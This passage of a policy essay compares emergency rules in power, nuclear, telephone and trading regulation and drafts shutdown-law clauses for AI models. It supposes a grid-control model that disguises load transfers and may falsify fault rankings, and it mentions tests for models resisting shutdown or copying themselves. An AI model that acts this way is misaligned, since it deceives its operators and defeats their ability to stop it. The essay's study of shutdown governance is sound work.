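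Congress limited orders that may conflict with environmental law. Such an order can require generation only during the hours needed to meet the emergency, must be as consistent as practicable with the environmental rules, and must minimize environmental damage. It expires after 90 days. Before renewing it, the department must consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental rule and either adopt the conditions that agency considers necessary or explain publicly why they would defeat the order's purpose.

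These limits have proved weaker than they look, because the Energy Secretary decides what counts as an emergency and can renew an order any number of times. On 23 May 2025 the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was due to close eight days later, to remain available. Neither its owner, Consumers Energy, nor the regional grid operator had asked for the order. The department renewed it in August, November and early 2026. A week after the first Campbell order, the department stopped two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania from closing, and by the end of the year it had issued similar orders for coal plants in other states.

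Wiseman and McHale write in *Governing the Energy Bottleneck* that the government has cited the needs of AI to justify keeping costly coal plants open. The government keeps these plants open under section 202(c), which it has also used since January 2026 to let grid operators switch data centres to their own backup generators.

Consumers Energy reported that complying with the Campbell order had cost it $29 million, net of electricity sales, in just over five weeks. Federal regulators allowed it to recover such costs from customers across much of the Midwest. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the order in court, arguing that there was no emergency. The government answered that electricity demand is rising faster than companies are building new plants. That may be true, but a shortage expected to last for years is quite different from the risk of losing two fragile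 power lines into Washington.

### What carries over to an AI service

California's system protects a company that decides to cut power, and section 202(c) protects one that the government has ordered to keep operating, but both protect only against certain consequences.

| | California's shutoffs | Section 202(c) orders |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The utility, under the regulator's rules | The Energy Secretary |
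| What the law forgives | The interruption; at least some claims for customers' losses | Breaches of environmental law that the order makes necessary |
| What it still punishes | Poor warnings, poor preparation and failure to weigh the harm | Disobeying the order; pollution the order did not make necessary |
| Who bears the loss | Customers without power | The plant's neighbours, and customers who pay for it |
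| When it ends | When the weather improves and the lines are safe | After 90 days if environmental rules are at stake, unless renewed |

California's commission lets the utility decide on power cuts, because the utility knows its equipment best, and reviews the decision afterwards. This approach suits AI in one important respect. A developer is also likely to know most about its own model, and requiring an official to approve every stop in advance would cause dangerous delays. But a utility knows which of its customers are hospitals and must by law find out who depends on medical equipment, while a developer selling through a cloud company may not have this information about its model's users.

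The comparison fails because the danger has a different source in each case. Electricity is the same product on a windy day as on a calm one, and it does no harm in the customer's home. The danger comes from a live line combined with strong wind and dry brush. The utility owns the line, which is why Gantner could blame PG&E for its condition, but the electricity itself is not defective. A safety stop on an AI model, by contrast, removes a product that is itself the source of the danger.

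A utility can often forecast a windstorm days ahead, and warning people does not make a fire more likely. A developer usually learns of a model's bad behaviour after it has begun. If it gave customers 48 hours' notice, they would keep using a model the developer believed to be dangerous during that time. An agent that reads its customer's messages might also learn of the planned shutdown. The Californian timetable therefore suits a precautionary withdrawal, such as one prompted by a weakness nobody has exploited, much better than an emergency.

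Restoring service is also different, because crews can inspect power lines once the wind drops, but nobody has a comparable test for a model. Many AI customers can switch to a substitute, whereas a household can't order electricity from another grid during a blackout. An AI shutdown may therefore do less damage than a power cut of the same length, if the substitute works.

*Gantner* is also a weak precedent for excusing AI developers. Suppose a hospital sued a developer for withdrawing a model, arguing that careless training had made the withdrawal necessary. Barring the suit would protect the decision to withdraw the model, as it protected PG&E's decision to cut power in California. But PG&E still answers to a commission that reviews its fire-prevention plans, investigates its shutoffs and can fine it. No regulator supervises how developers train their models nearly as closely, so the hospital's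 suit might be the only penalty for the carelessness.

A power modelled on section 202(c) would let a government order a developer to keep a model running because essential services depended on it. The 2015 amendment works partly because officials know roughly how much a coal plant emits in an hour and can reduce the harm by reducing the hours. It is harder to estimate what a model that disguises its actions will do in the next hour. Excusing the developer for rules it breaks while following the order would also not help the people the model harmed.

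The Potomac River order still contains a useful idea, which is to keep the dangerous system in reserve and use only as much of it as the emergency requires. For the northern electricity company, that would mean stopping the model from transferring load on Thursday night but letting it rank faults until the gale had passed. If repairs kept pace with the faults, the company could disconnect the model entirely. Mirant's plant had to be ready for about eighteen months because Washington needed new power lines. The electricity company would need the model only until it had trained enough engineers to work without it, which would also take longer than a weekend.

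## Emergency exceptions in nuclear, telephone and trading rules

California's regulator had to infer the power to cut electricity from a general duty to keep the public safe, whereas nuclear, telephone and trading regulators have written emergency exceptions into their rules. The telephone and trading exceptions excuse a break in service, so they are close comparisons for shutting down an AI system. The nuclear exception is a less close comparison because it lets staff break a safety rule when following it would endanger the public, but it has the most carefully designed procedure of the three.

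### Breaking a reactor's licence conditions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attaches conditions to every reactor's licence, including technical specifications, which set detailed limits on how staff may run the plant. Section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations allows staff to depart from these conditions in an emergency.

The NRC wrote this exception after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Staff needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that use compressed nitrogen to push cooling water into the reactor, to keep the nitrogen out of the core. According to an NRC paper from the early 1980s, nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the technical specifications prohibited the action.

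Reactor staff may now take "reasonable action" that breaks the licence if it is "immediately needed" to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". The NRC has put the same test into its newer reactor rules, in the *Facility licensee requirements* of the Code of Federal Regulations.

The words "immediately apparent" protect staff from being judged in hindsight. An investigator with a month to study the event may find a lawful alternative, but the action was still permissible if nobody could reasonably have seen that alternative at the time. The action itself must also have been reasonable.

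A licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who can approve it. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them. They don't need an operator's licence or the senior operator's agreement.

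Some in the industry had doubted this, because a security-plan template required the highest-ranking official to get a senior operator's approval. The NRC answered that plants could keep that stricter arrangement but didn't have to. The minimum rule works well at night, because a running reactor always has a senior operator on duty and nobody has to wait to reach an executive.

### What a plant must report, and when

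The plant must tell the NRC about a departure as soon as practical and always within one hour. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets different deadlines for different types of event.

| Event | Deadline for telling the NRC |
|---|---|
| Staff depart from the technical specifications in an emergency | 1 hour |
| Staff begin a shutdown that the technical specifications require | 4 hours |
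| The protection system shuts down a running reactor, outside a planned sequence | 4 hours |
| Staff find a fault that could have prevented a safe shutdown | 8 hours |

A plant must therefore report breaking the rules sooner than it must report an ordinary emergency shutdown. During the event, it must also immediately report worsening conditions, the results of its assessments, whether its protective measures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If the NRC asks, the plant must keep a line open continuously.

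The eight-hour report covers a weakness in the means of stopping the reactor, even if nobody needed to stop it. A single failed component doesn't require this report if a duplicate in the same system was available and able to do the same job.

The NRC does not appear to publish how often plants have used the exception. It could compile a count, because operators must report every use. That count would help show whether plants treat the exception as a last resort or as a convenience.

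The exception doesn't remove the fear of punishment entirely, because the NRC can still decide that a departure failed the test. The commissioners discussed this when they approved the proposed rule in July 1982. Commissioner Roberts said the agency should carefully consider the circumstances before taking enforcement action, according to the NRC's record of the vote.

Staff at a nuclear plant can break its licence on their own authority to protect the public, but they need the NRC's agreement to break it just to keep the plant running. If a temporary breach of a technical specification would force the plant to reduce power or shut down with no benefit to safety, the plant can ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes this procedure.

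The newer rules also put safety ahead of service in everyday operation. A reactor may adjust its output to follow grid demand only if an automatic system or an operator can immediately refuse a demand that might threaten safety.

These details may change because the NRC is revising all its regulations under a presidential order, as its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains.

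### Stopping a telephone service first and applying afterwards

Section 214 of the US Communications Act is much closer to a pure continuity duty. It forbids a telephone company to discontinue, reduce or impair service to a community without permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). An older version of *Procedures for discontinuance, reduction or impairment*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to write to the affected customers and notify the state's utility regulator, its governor and the Secretary of Defense. That procedure suits the planned retirement of a service but not an emergency such as a flooded exchange.

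The FCC has a separate rule for emergencies, section 63.63 of its regulations, *Emergency discontinuance, reduction, or impairment of service* (2017). It covers interruptions that result from "conditions beyond the control" of the company when the company has not restored the service or provided a comparable one within a reasonable time, which for most services is up to 60 days. The company must then file a request as soon as practicable, and no later than 65 days after the conditions that caused the interruption.

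Suppose a flood destroys an exchange and the company takes as long as the rules allow.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The flood stops the service; the company needs no permission |
| 60 | The reasonable time for restoring the service runs out |
| 65 | The company files its request, and a 60-day permission takes effect |
| 80 | The FCC's time to object to the request runs out |
| 115 | The company must ask for a renewal if it needs one |
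| 125 | The permission expires |

The request must give the date of the interruption, the area affected, the cause and the expected length. The company must also explain why it could not have foreseen the problem in time to prevent the interruption, and what it is doing to restore the service.

To renew the permission, the company must show that the conditions are likely to continue and what it has done to restore or replace the service. If service returns early, it must tell the FCC promptly. The FCC can also make the permission indefinite or permanent if the company asks and makes a proper case, according to the Code of Federal Regulations as it stood in February 2026.

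The need to explain and renew discourages a company from using a storm as an excuse to abandon unprofitable customers. But a town could be without telephones for two months before the company had to file anything under this rule, although separate outage rules require much earlier notice of large failures.

A deliberate safety stop would fit this exception badly, because the developer chooses to withdraw its own model over a fault in a product it built. The developer could argue that the danger was beyond its control even if the withdrawal was not, but it would then struggle to answer the FCC's question about foresight if it had skipped a test or ignored a warning. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 is arguably beyond the company's control, but Anthropic restored Fable 5 well within the 60 days.

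### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trades generally made up about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made unintended trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

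Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the server the technician missed, the setting still activated Power Peg.

Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had filled the original order. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, and it never retested Power Peg. The eighth server therefore could not detect when an order had been filled, and it kept sending more. From 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. When Knight stopped it, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

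Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned, and its technicians looked for the cause while it kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they restored the earlier code on the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Replacing the northern electricity company's model with an unchecked earlier version carries the same risk of spreading a fault.

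Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The first went out at about 8:01 a.m. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

The loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the software ran. If it grew evenly, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The figure might have been lower, because a smaller number of unwanted shares is easier to sell without moving the price.

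The staff lacked instructions, and the SEC concluded that they needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Nothing in its findings suggests that a duty to keep trading prevented them from disconnecting it. Confusion among staff also prolonged OpenAI's unauthorised run in September 2026. A legal right to stop would not have helped much in either case.

Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders directly to exchanges, including by limiting both individual orders and total exposure. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but no software enforced it.

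The electricity company made a similar mistake when it limited each load transfer but not the total. A cap on the total load moved within an hour could have stopped the disguised transfers automatically, without anyone having to work out why the model was making them.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a disaster-recovery test. The test ran over a weekend, and on Monday one of the firm's trading desks was still using the test data to generate prices. Knight restricted that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether other systems could also send faulty orders.

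### A kill function inside a continuity plan

Since January 2018, Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has required any investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel "any or all" of its unexecuted orders at every venue it is connected to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so it can stop one program without stopping the rest.

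Article 14 requires the same firm to have a business continuity plan that covers the loss of staff, data centres and outside suppliers, and includes a backup site where the firm's size justifies one. The plan must also contain the firm's policy on using the kill function and its arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, according to *Business continuity arrangements*, the version published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The firm must be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading, and it must test the plan every year.

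Keeping the two in one plan is useful because each affects the other. A kill function alone would not have saved Knight, since it cancels waiting orders but cannot reverse completed trades. Knight also needed to stop the router from sending new orders and to decide what to do with billions of dollars of shares. The European plan has to cover these further steps, including other ways of managing the remaining positions.

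Some trading firms also have a duty to stay in the market. Market makers continuously offer to buy and sell so that other investors can trade when they want to. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* requires market makers that use algorithms to sign an agreement with the trading venue and to offer prices for at least half of each day's continuous trading hours.

The kill function cancels those prices, so a market maker that uses it also stops performing its duty. But the duty covers only half the trading day. On an exchange with eight and a half hours of continuous trading, the firm can be absent for four and a quarter hours a day without an excuse, far longer than a 99.9% uptime promise allows in a month.

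Only exceptional circumstances excuse a longer absence. Better Regulation's *Exceptional circumstances* reproduces Article 3, whose list includes extreme volatility across most of a market segment, war, industrial action, civil unrest, cyber sabotage and disorderly trading. The list also covers technical faults that prevent the firm from managing its risks prudently, so the firm's own broken software can excuse an absence.

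The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) requires trading venues to identify and publish exceptional circumstances and to have clear procedures for returning to normal. A venue can observe a market-wide disturbance directly, but for a fault inside a single firm it relies largely on what the firm tells it.

### How the exceptions compare

| | Nuclear | Telephone | Trading |
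|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A licensed senior operator, or someone more senior | The company at first, then the FCC | The firm uses the kill function; the venue identifies market-wide emergencies |
| How fast | At once, after approval on site | Service has already stopped; the request can take 65 days | At once |
| What they must show | The public needs the action immediately and no permitted alternative is apparent | The cause was beyond the company's control and it could not have foreseen it in time | Nothing for a short stop; a listed circumstance for a longer absence |
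| Check on abuse | A report within an hour, continued contact and possible enforcement | Permission expires, and renewal needs evidence | Published circumstances, identifiable orders and minimum hours |
| Who is hurt by a needless use | Possibly the plant's neighbours | Customers without a service | Mostly the firm, with some cost to other traders |

Under all of these rules, the person facing the emergency can act without first getting a regulator's approval. Later checks are strictest where that person could harm others or profit from a false claim. A telephone company might save money by never repairing a rural line, so it has to prove that it tried to repair it. A trading firm that stops for no reason mainly loses its own income, so it can cancel its orders without proving anything.

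AI developers have something in common with both. Lost usage fees discourage needless stops, but a developer may also want to be rid of an old model that is expensive to run, and could conveniently tell customers that the reason was safety. The telephone rule's expiring permission is a good safeguard against this, because the developer would have to explain periodically why the model was still unavailable and what it had offered instead. Sixty days is probably far too long for a hospital, but a shorter period could work the same way.

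The one-hour nuclear report would also transfer easily to AI, and would be much faster than the reports that the AI Kill Switch Act and the European and British incident rules call for. A developer that has just withdrawn a model could tell a regulator within the hour which model it had stopped and what it had seen, and explain later. The nuclear rule covers information about behaviour that staff don't understand, which would be especially suitable for AI because developers often can't explain why a model did something.

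Regulators could also copy the NRC's requirement to report a defective means of shutdown. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September without interrupting any customer's service, so a rule based on outages would not have required a report. A rule like the NRC's would have required one within hours, and other developers could then have checked whether their own stops had the same defect.

An electricity company or hospital could borrow from the trading rules and have one plan, tested every year, that covers both stopping the model and working without it. This would suit operators better than a duty only to install a switch, such as the EU AI Act's stop button, because they would also have to decide who takes over the work.

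### What AI lacks

The nuclear exception depends heavily on the person who approves the action. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody may act as an operator or senior operator without a personal licence from the NRC. The NRC can therefore leave much to the judgement of one person on shift, because it knows what training that person has had and can ask what a competent senior operator would have done.

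An engineer on duty at an AI developer needs no licence and has no professional standard to follow. Even if the engineer is very able, a regulator reviewing a shutdown would find it hard to define a reasonable action. One expert might think eleven disguised load transfers justified withdrawing the model from every customer, while another might see them as a software fault to fix after the weekend.

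Section 50.54(x) also works because it covers the exceptions to a large body of analysis. Before a reactor gets its licence, engineers study how it would behave in normal operation, during disturbances and in accidents, and they base its operating procedures on those studies. Three Mile Island exposed a gap in this work. Developers test their models extensively, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a model can fail or the right response to each. An emergency clause for AI would have to cover most of the serious cases, and staff would use it with much less guidance.

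Reactor staff also know what a safe state looks like. The reporting rules list the key safety functions, including shutting the reactor down, removing the heat it continues to produce and containing radioactive material, and staff can measure whether these are working. At the electricity company, engineers would have to trace each unfinished load transfer by hand to know whether the network was safe.

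Trading firms have a different advantage: their failures are easy to measure. Software could have compared the dollar value of Knight's unwanted holdings with a limit. A firm can run the same check on an AI system that moves money or electrical load, but not on a model that gives subtly bad medical advice, because there is no running total to check. When one market maker stops, others usually continue to offer prices, whereas a hospital that loses its model may have no substitute ready.

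The telephone rule depends on everyone being able to see the emergency. Customers know when the line is dead, and an inspector can visit a flooded exchange. A dangerous AI model may seem to be working normally, so its developer would be asking customers and officials to accept an interruption because of evidence in the developer's own logs.

Finally, a reactor's senior operator is in the plant and knows both the danger and the likely effect of acting. In the electricity company's case, the developer has the evidence about the model, while the company knows about the gale, the six engineers and the state of the network. Neither could properly apply the nuclear test alone, so the developer would have to phone the company before judging whether a milder action was good enough.

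If the company did phone on Thursday night, the test would probably justify disabling the model's load transfers at once. Withdrawing the model completely would be harder to justify while that milder restriction was available, unless the company found that the model's fault rankings were also dishonest.

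## Drafting a law that requires both

The nuclear test is whether the public needs immediate protection. A company deciding whether to stop its own model will also consider what stopping it would cost, and a law can change that cost.

### What makes a company stop

Shutting down a model costs the developer money whether or not the danger is real, while leaving it on costs the developer money only if the danger is real. A developer that considers only its own finances will therefore shut the model down when the probability of danger, multiplied by what it would lose if it left a dangerous model on, exceeds its cost of shutting down.

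Suppose shutting down a model would cost its developer $30 million, and leaving it on would cost $500 million if the model is in fact dangerous. Shutting down then makes financial sense only if the probability of danger is above 6% (30/500), so a developer that estimates it at 4% would leave the model on. A safe harbour against customers' claims might cut the cost of shutting down to $5 million, which would lower the threshold to 1%. An operator can make the same calculation with its own figures.

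The calculation leaves out everyone else's losses. Under the safe harbour, customers bear the other $25 million themselves instead of recovering it. If customers lose $95 million in all when the model stops and the developer loses $5 million in sales, the total cost is $100 million. The table shows when a stop is worthwhile after counting everyone's losses.

| Harm to others if the danger is real | Total harm, with the developer's $500 million | Probability that justifies a stop |
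|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | 20% |
| $1.5 billion | $2 billion | 5% |
| $9.5 billion | $10 billion | 1% |

In every row, the developer's own threshold for stopping is 6% without the safe harbour and 1% with it. The safe harbour therefore leads the developer to the right decision about a model that might do $9.5 billion of harm to others. If the model threatens only the developer, the safe harbour encourages a stop at a twentieth of the probability that would justify one. A statute should protect stops only for serious dangers to other people, and should make the developer consider its customers' losses before it stops a model.

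A law could also raise the developer's own loss above $500 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm in the middle row, it would lose $2 billion, and its threshold would fall to 1.5% without any safe harbour. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that American liability law does not yet do enough. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and a win would raise the $500 million figure. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so liability alone won't make it take a $50 billion danger seriously enough.

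Real decisions are much less tidy than these sums. The choice is usually between stopping now and investigating for another three hours, and eleven log entries can't show whether the danger is 1% or 6%. Whatever the precise figures, though, a law that encourages early stops must expect most of them to look like mistakes afterwards. Of a hundred stops made right at the 6% threshold, about 94 would turn out to have been unnecessary, and at 1% about 99 would.

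### Two drafts to build on

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus from January, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends.

Governor Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024 but has since changed his position. On 16 November his administration published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends that state officials be able to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the report has no legal force until the legislature acts. Press accounts of the report mention no safe harbour, compensation or duty to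 keep a fallback.

### Safety prevails over continuity

A statute could provide that an interruption does not breach a continuity duty in any law, licence or contract if a safety stop reasonably required it. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is a precedent, since it excuses a power plant that breaks environmental rules to obey an emergency order. Without such a rule, a data-centre operator could face conflicting duties to shut a model down and keep it running. A customer that had negotiated a promise of uninterrupted service could ask a judge to order the operator to turn a dangerous model back on.

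Lives may be at stake whether the model is shut down or kept running. Hospitals have continuity duties because patients die when services fail, so a hospital told that safety comes first still wouldn't know whether to disconnect the model.

The rule should therefore remove the penalty for interrupting service but keep the duty to consider the people affected. California's rules for power shutoffs already work this way. The statute should also prohibit contracts from excluding the rule, because otherwise the largest customers would negotiate to remove it.

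### Who decides

Someone has to work out from the facts of an incident how to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues list what that person must find out: where the incident comes from, the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to verify the result. In the electricity company's case, two companies each have some of the answers. If the law doesn't give anyone this job, staff will probably do what Knight Capital's technicians did and look for the cause while the system keeps running.

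The nuclear rule gives the decision to a named person who is always on duty. An AI statute could give powers to three such people. The developer's duty officer could restrict or stop a model without asking an executive, and the operator's duty engineer could disconnect the operator's own systems. An official could order a stop only if the developer could not or would not act. This limit on the official follows the California report, which gives the developer the first responsibility, according to Al Bayan's Arabic article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

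Giving three people this power makes mistaken shutdowns more likely. If each had a 2% chance of stopping the model by mistake in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 6%. That added risk seems worth accepting so that no single reluctant person can keep a dangerous model on.

A more serious worry is that the developer might use safety as a pretext for dropping an unprofitable service or an unwelcome customer. Requiring the developer to report a shutdown to a regulator within an hour, with the evidence, would deter most such abuse, though it would work badly for a classified system.

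Britain would also struggle to impose a duty officer on a developer in California. It could instead bar essential services from buying a model for control work from any developer that had not named a duty officer. This would put the legal duty on a British company, much as the EU's financial rules put the duty to suspend a supplier on the bank.

### A safe state and a fallback before the model goes live

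This clause would bar an operator of an essential service from handing a task to a model until the operator had shown that it could halt the model without causing harm and could do the task without the model at the busiest time. The clause takes its safe-state requirement from the EU AI Act, and its yearly test of a single plan for both shutdown and continuity from the European trading rules.

A fallback is more useful than a safe harbour because it lowers the cost of an early stop for everyone, not just the developer. If a fallback cut the customers' losses from $95 million to $15 million, the total cost of a stop would fall to $20 million, and a danger like the one in the middle row of the table would justify a stop at a probability of 1% instead of 5%.

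Developers must prepare too. The California report would have them demonstrate that they can shut down their models. Al Bayan reports that independent bodies would periodically test whether a model can resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers, and that developers would prepare procedures with their cloud suppliers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Under the US House of Representatives bill, binding rules on shutdown capability are due 90 days after enactment and voluntary standards for shutting a system down at 180 days, so companies could have to build the mechanism before they saw the guidance.

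The obvious objection is the cost of paying people the company rarely needs. The northern electricity company would need 12 engineers to keep six on duty around the clock, but it has six. If each extra engineer cost £80,000 a year, the total would be £480,000, the same as the company pays for the model. That is 53p a year for each of its 900,000 customers.

A rural clinic could not spread the cost so widely. The law could let small operators share a fallback, and could set lighter requirements for a model that only gives advice than for one that controls the flow of electricity. Every operator would first need a list of where it uses AI. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that such a list should record which critical processes contain a model, who provides it, and what data and systems it connects to.

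### Notice to the operators who depend on the model

An AI law could follow California's rules on warning hospitals before a power shutoff. It could require the developer to keep a register of essential operators that use its models for listed tasks, with a phone number for each that someone answers at any hour. Cloud hosts would have to give the developer their own customers' details or pass the shutdown warning on to those customers.

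The developer would call before the stop if possible, and otherwise within 15 minutes after it. The caller would say which functions were stopping, what the developer had seen and how long the stop might last. Without this clause, a hospital might learn of a withdrawal from an error message, and its staff would not know whether to trust the answers the model had given that day.

The US bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. This is sensible, since the reports may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But it also means that a hospital could not use those laws to find out what the developer had told the government, so it would depend on the developer to tell it.

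The developer should telephone a person, because an agent might read a written warning. The developer should never delay the stop until that person answers. Ten staff making five-minute calls to 400 operators would need three hours and 20 minutes, so the developer would have to send most operators an automatic alert and call only those whose models control physical equipment.

### A safe harbour for stops in good faith

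The US bill excuses trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days. This protects a company that falls short of the bill's requirements, but not one whose customers sue it for shutting down its AI.

A better clause would protect a person from penalties and damages for an interruption if they believed, on evidence recorded at the time, that the system posed a serious danger to others. They must also have chosen the least disruptive adequate measure that was immediately apparent. The phrase "immediately apparent" comes from the nuclear rule. The clause would not protect a developer that gave no notice or that stopped the model to save money.

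A developer whose own carelessness made the stop necessary is a much harder case. If a hospital could sue over the careless training, it would claim the same losses, and stopping would cost the developer as much as before. Barring such suits, as the California Supreme Court did in *Gantner*, would leave the carelessness unpunished.

One solution is for the regulator to fine the developer for the careless training itself, with the same fine whether the developer stopped the model early or late. The developer would also remain fully liable for any harm the model did while it was running. Stopping the model would then never increase what the developer owes, but delaying might. The regulator would need enough expertise to recognise careless training, which it may not have at first.

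### Compensation

A safe harbour leaves customers with their losses. Some will be hospitals and power companies that did nothing wrong, and they would have good reason to lobby against every shutdown. Two models for compensating them are the payments that US regulators set for power plants ordered to stay open and the court-ordered compensation in NC12, the defeated British shutdown clause.

Court cases would be slow, and judges would have to decide who was at fault. A fund could instead pay essential operators a standard amount for extra staff, equipment and similar costs, whether or not the alarm turned out to be false. Developers could finance it through a levy. If they sold $10 billion of AI services a year to essential operators, a levy of 0.5% would raise $50 million a year, so a single stop that cost those operators $95 million would use up nearly two years' levy income.

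An operator that expects payment might prepare less, for example by not training its engineers, so the fund should pay only operators that have passed their yearly test. A levy is also better than public money, because an official who had to find $95 million in a departmental budget might hesitate to order a necessary stop.

### Time limits and review

An emergency power without an end date tends to last. A law could follow the telephone rules, where the permission expires. An official's order to stop a model could last 72 hours and then need written reasons for each renewal of up to 14 days. The order that removed Fable 5 in June lasted about 18 days, so under this rule officials would have had to justify it in writing twice. Operators that depend on the model should have a right to give evidence at each renewal, which no American proposal clearly offers them.

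Speed also raises a constitutional question in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the lawsuits that restrictions on dangerous AI might provoke, concluded that a system of approvals may trigger procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure when the government takes away liberty or property. The California report tries to provide both speed and a fair procedure. An order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily.

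The repeated orders to keep the Campbell coal plant open show that expiry dates do not always restrain officials. A judge, not the official who issued the order, should therefore decide on any renewal after the first. Expiry dates also create the risk that a dangerous model might return because someone missed a deadline. To reduce that risk, expiry should only let the developer decide whether to restart the model, and the developer would remain liable for any harm it did.

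### Bringing the model back

Without conditions for restoration, a supplier may declare a model safe because compensation is mounting, or a government may keep it shut down during an unrelated negotiation. The California report proposes that officials lift an order once the imminent danger has passed and that an investigation follow every order. Those two steps should stay separate, unlike in NC12.

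Proving that a model has improved is difficult. The electricity company's model disguised 11 of 2,000 transfers, or 0.55%. To show with 95% confidence that a repair had cut the rate to a tenth of that, the developer would need about 5,450 cases with no disguised transfers. The company generates that many in about four years. A clause that demanded proof of good behaviour would either keep the model off indefinitely or become a formality.

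The law should therefore accept different evidence, either from the developer that it has repaired the cause or from the operator that a control outside the model would make a repeat harmless. For the electricity company, that control could be software that caps the total load the model moves in an hour. Functions could return one at a time. Although a single person could stop the model, restoring each function would require the agreement of both the developer and the operator.

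### Objections to shutdown powers in general

Some critics think governments should not have this power at all. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "extraordinarily dangerous" if a government abuses it. The article cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because of fears for free speech. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use such a power, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

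The complaint about vague triggers is fair. Under the US bill, a customer-service model that kept offering unauthorised refunds might count as out of control. A narrower trigger would require both evidence of the behaviour and a serious risk of a listed harm, such as deaths or the loss of an essential service. That test would cover the electricity company's model but not the refund model.

The argument against having any shutdown power is weaker, because the US government used one in June. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that the order to Anthropic revealed enormous government power with no coherent framework for when to use it. Refusing to pass a shutdown law would leave that power in place. A new law would restrain it only if it also required officials to use the new procedure, not export controls, to stop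 a model for safety reasons.

An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a mandatory kill switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will find. This would be a strong argument against giving officials a remote control. A developer that hosts its own model can already turn it off, so the law can instead require officials to send their orders to the developer's duty officer. An attacker might still impersonate an official and shut down a thousand hospitals' models with one message, so the officer would need a reliable way to check who sent the order.

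Thierer also predicts "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the rule requires and nothing more. This is a risk for any duty that a company can satisfy by producing a document, so the yearly test should measure results, such as how many faults engineers clear in an hour at storm volume. Even then, an operator may train for the test and neglect everything else. Thierer's example, the slow growth of commercial drones in America, concerns approvals before launch, and he gives no evidence that emergency stop rules have the same effect.

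He is probably right that the US government could not act quickly enough in many emergencies, so the developer should decide first. He also points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government, which made a similar point, rejected a kill switch in September. This draft deals with British or American operators' reliance on models that they may have to turn off. That is a smaller problem than a hostile foreign model, which no clause in the draft would stop.

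TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a government shutdown could endanger business continuity for any company without a second model ready. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that shutdown triggers used too aggressively, or without clear standards, could cause economic harm, though he expects clear rules to make companies more willing to invest in AI. The drafted clauses would give essential services a tested fallback, a call and compensation, while a small accountancy firm, which might be least able to pay for a second supplier, would get an automatic message at best.

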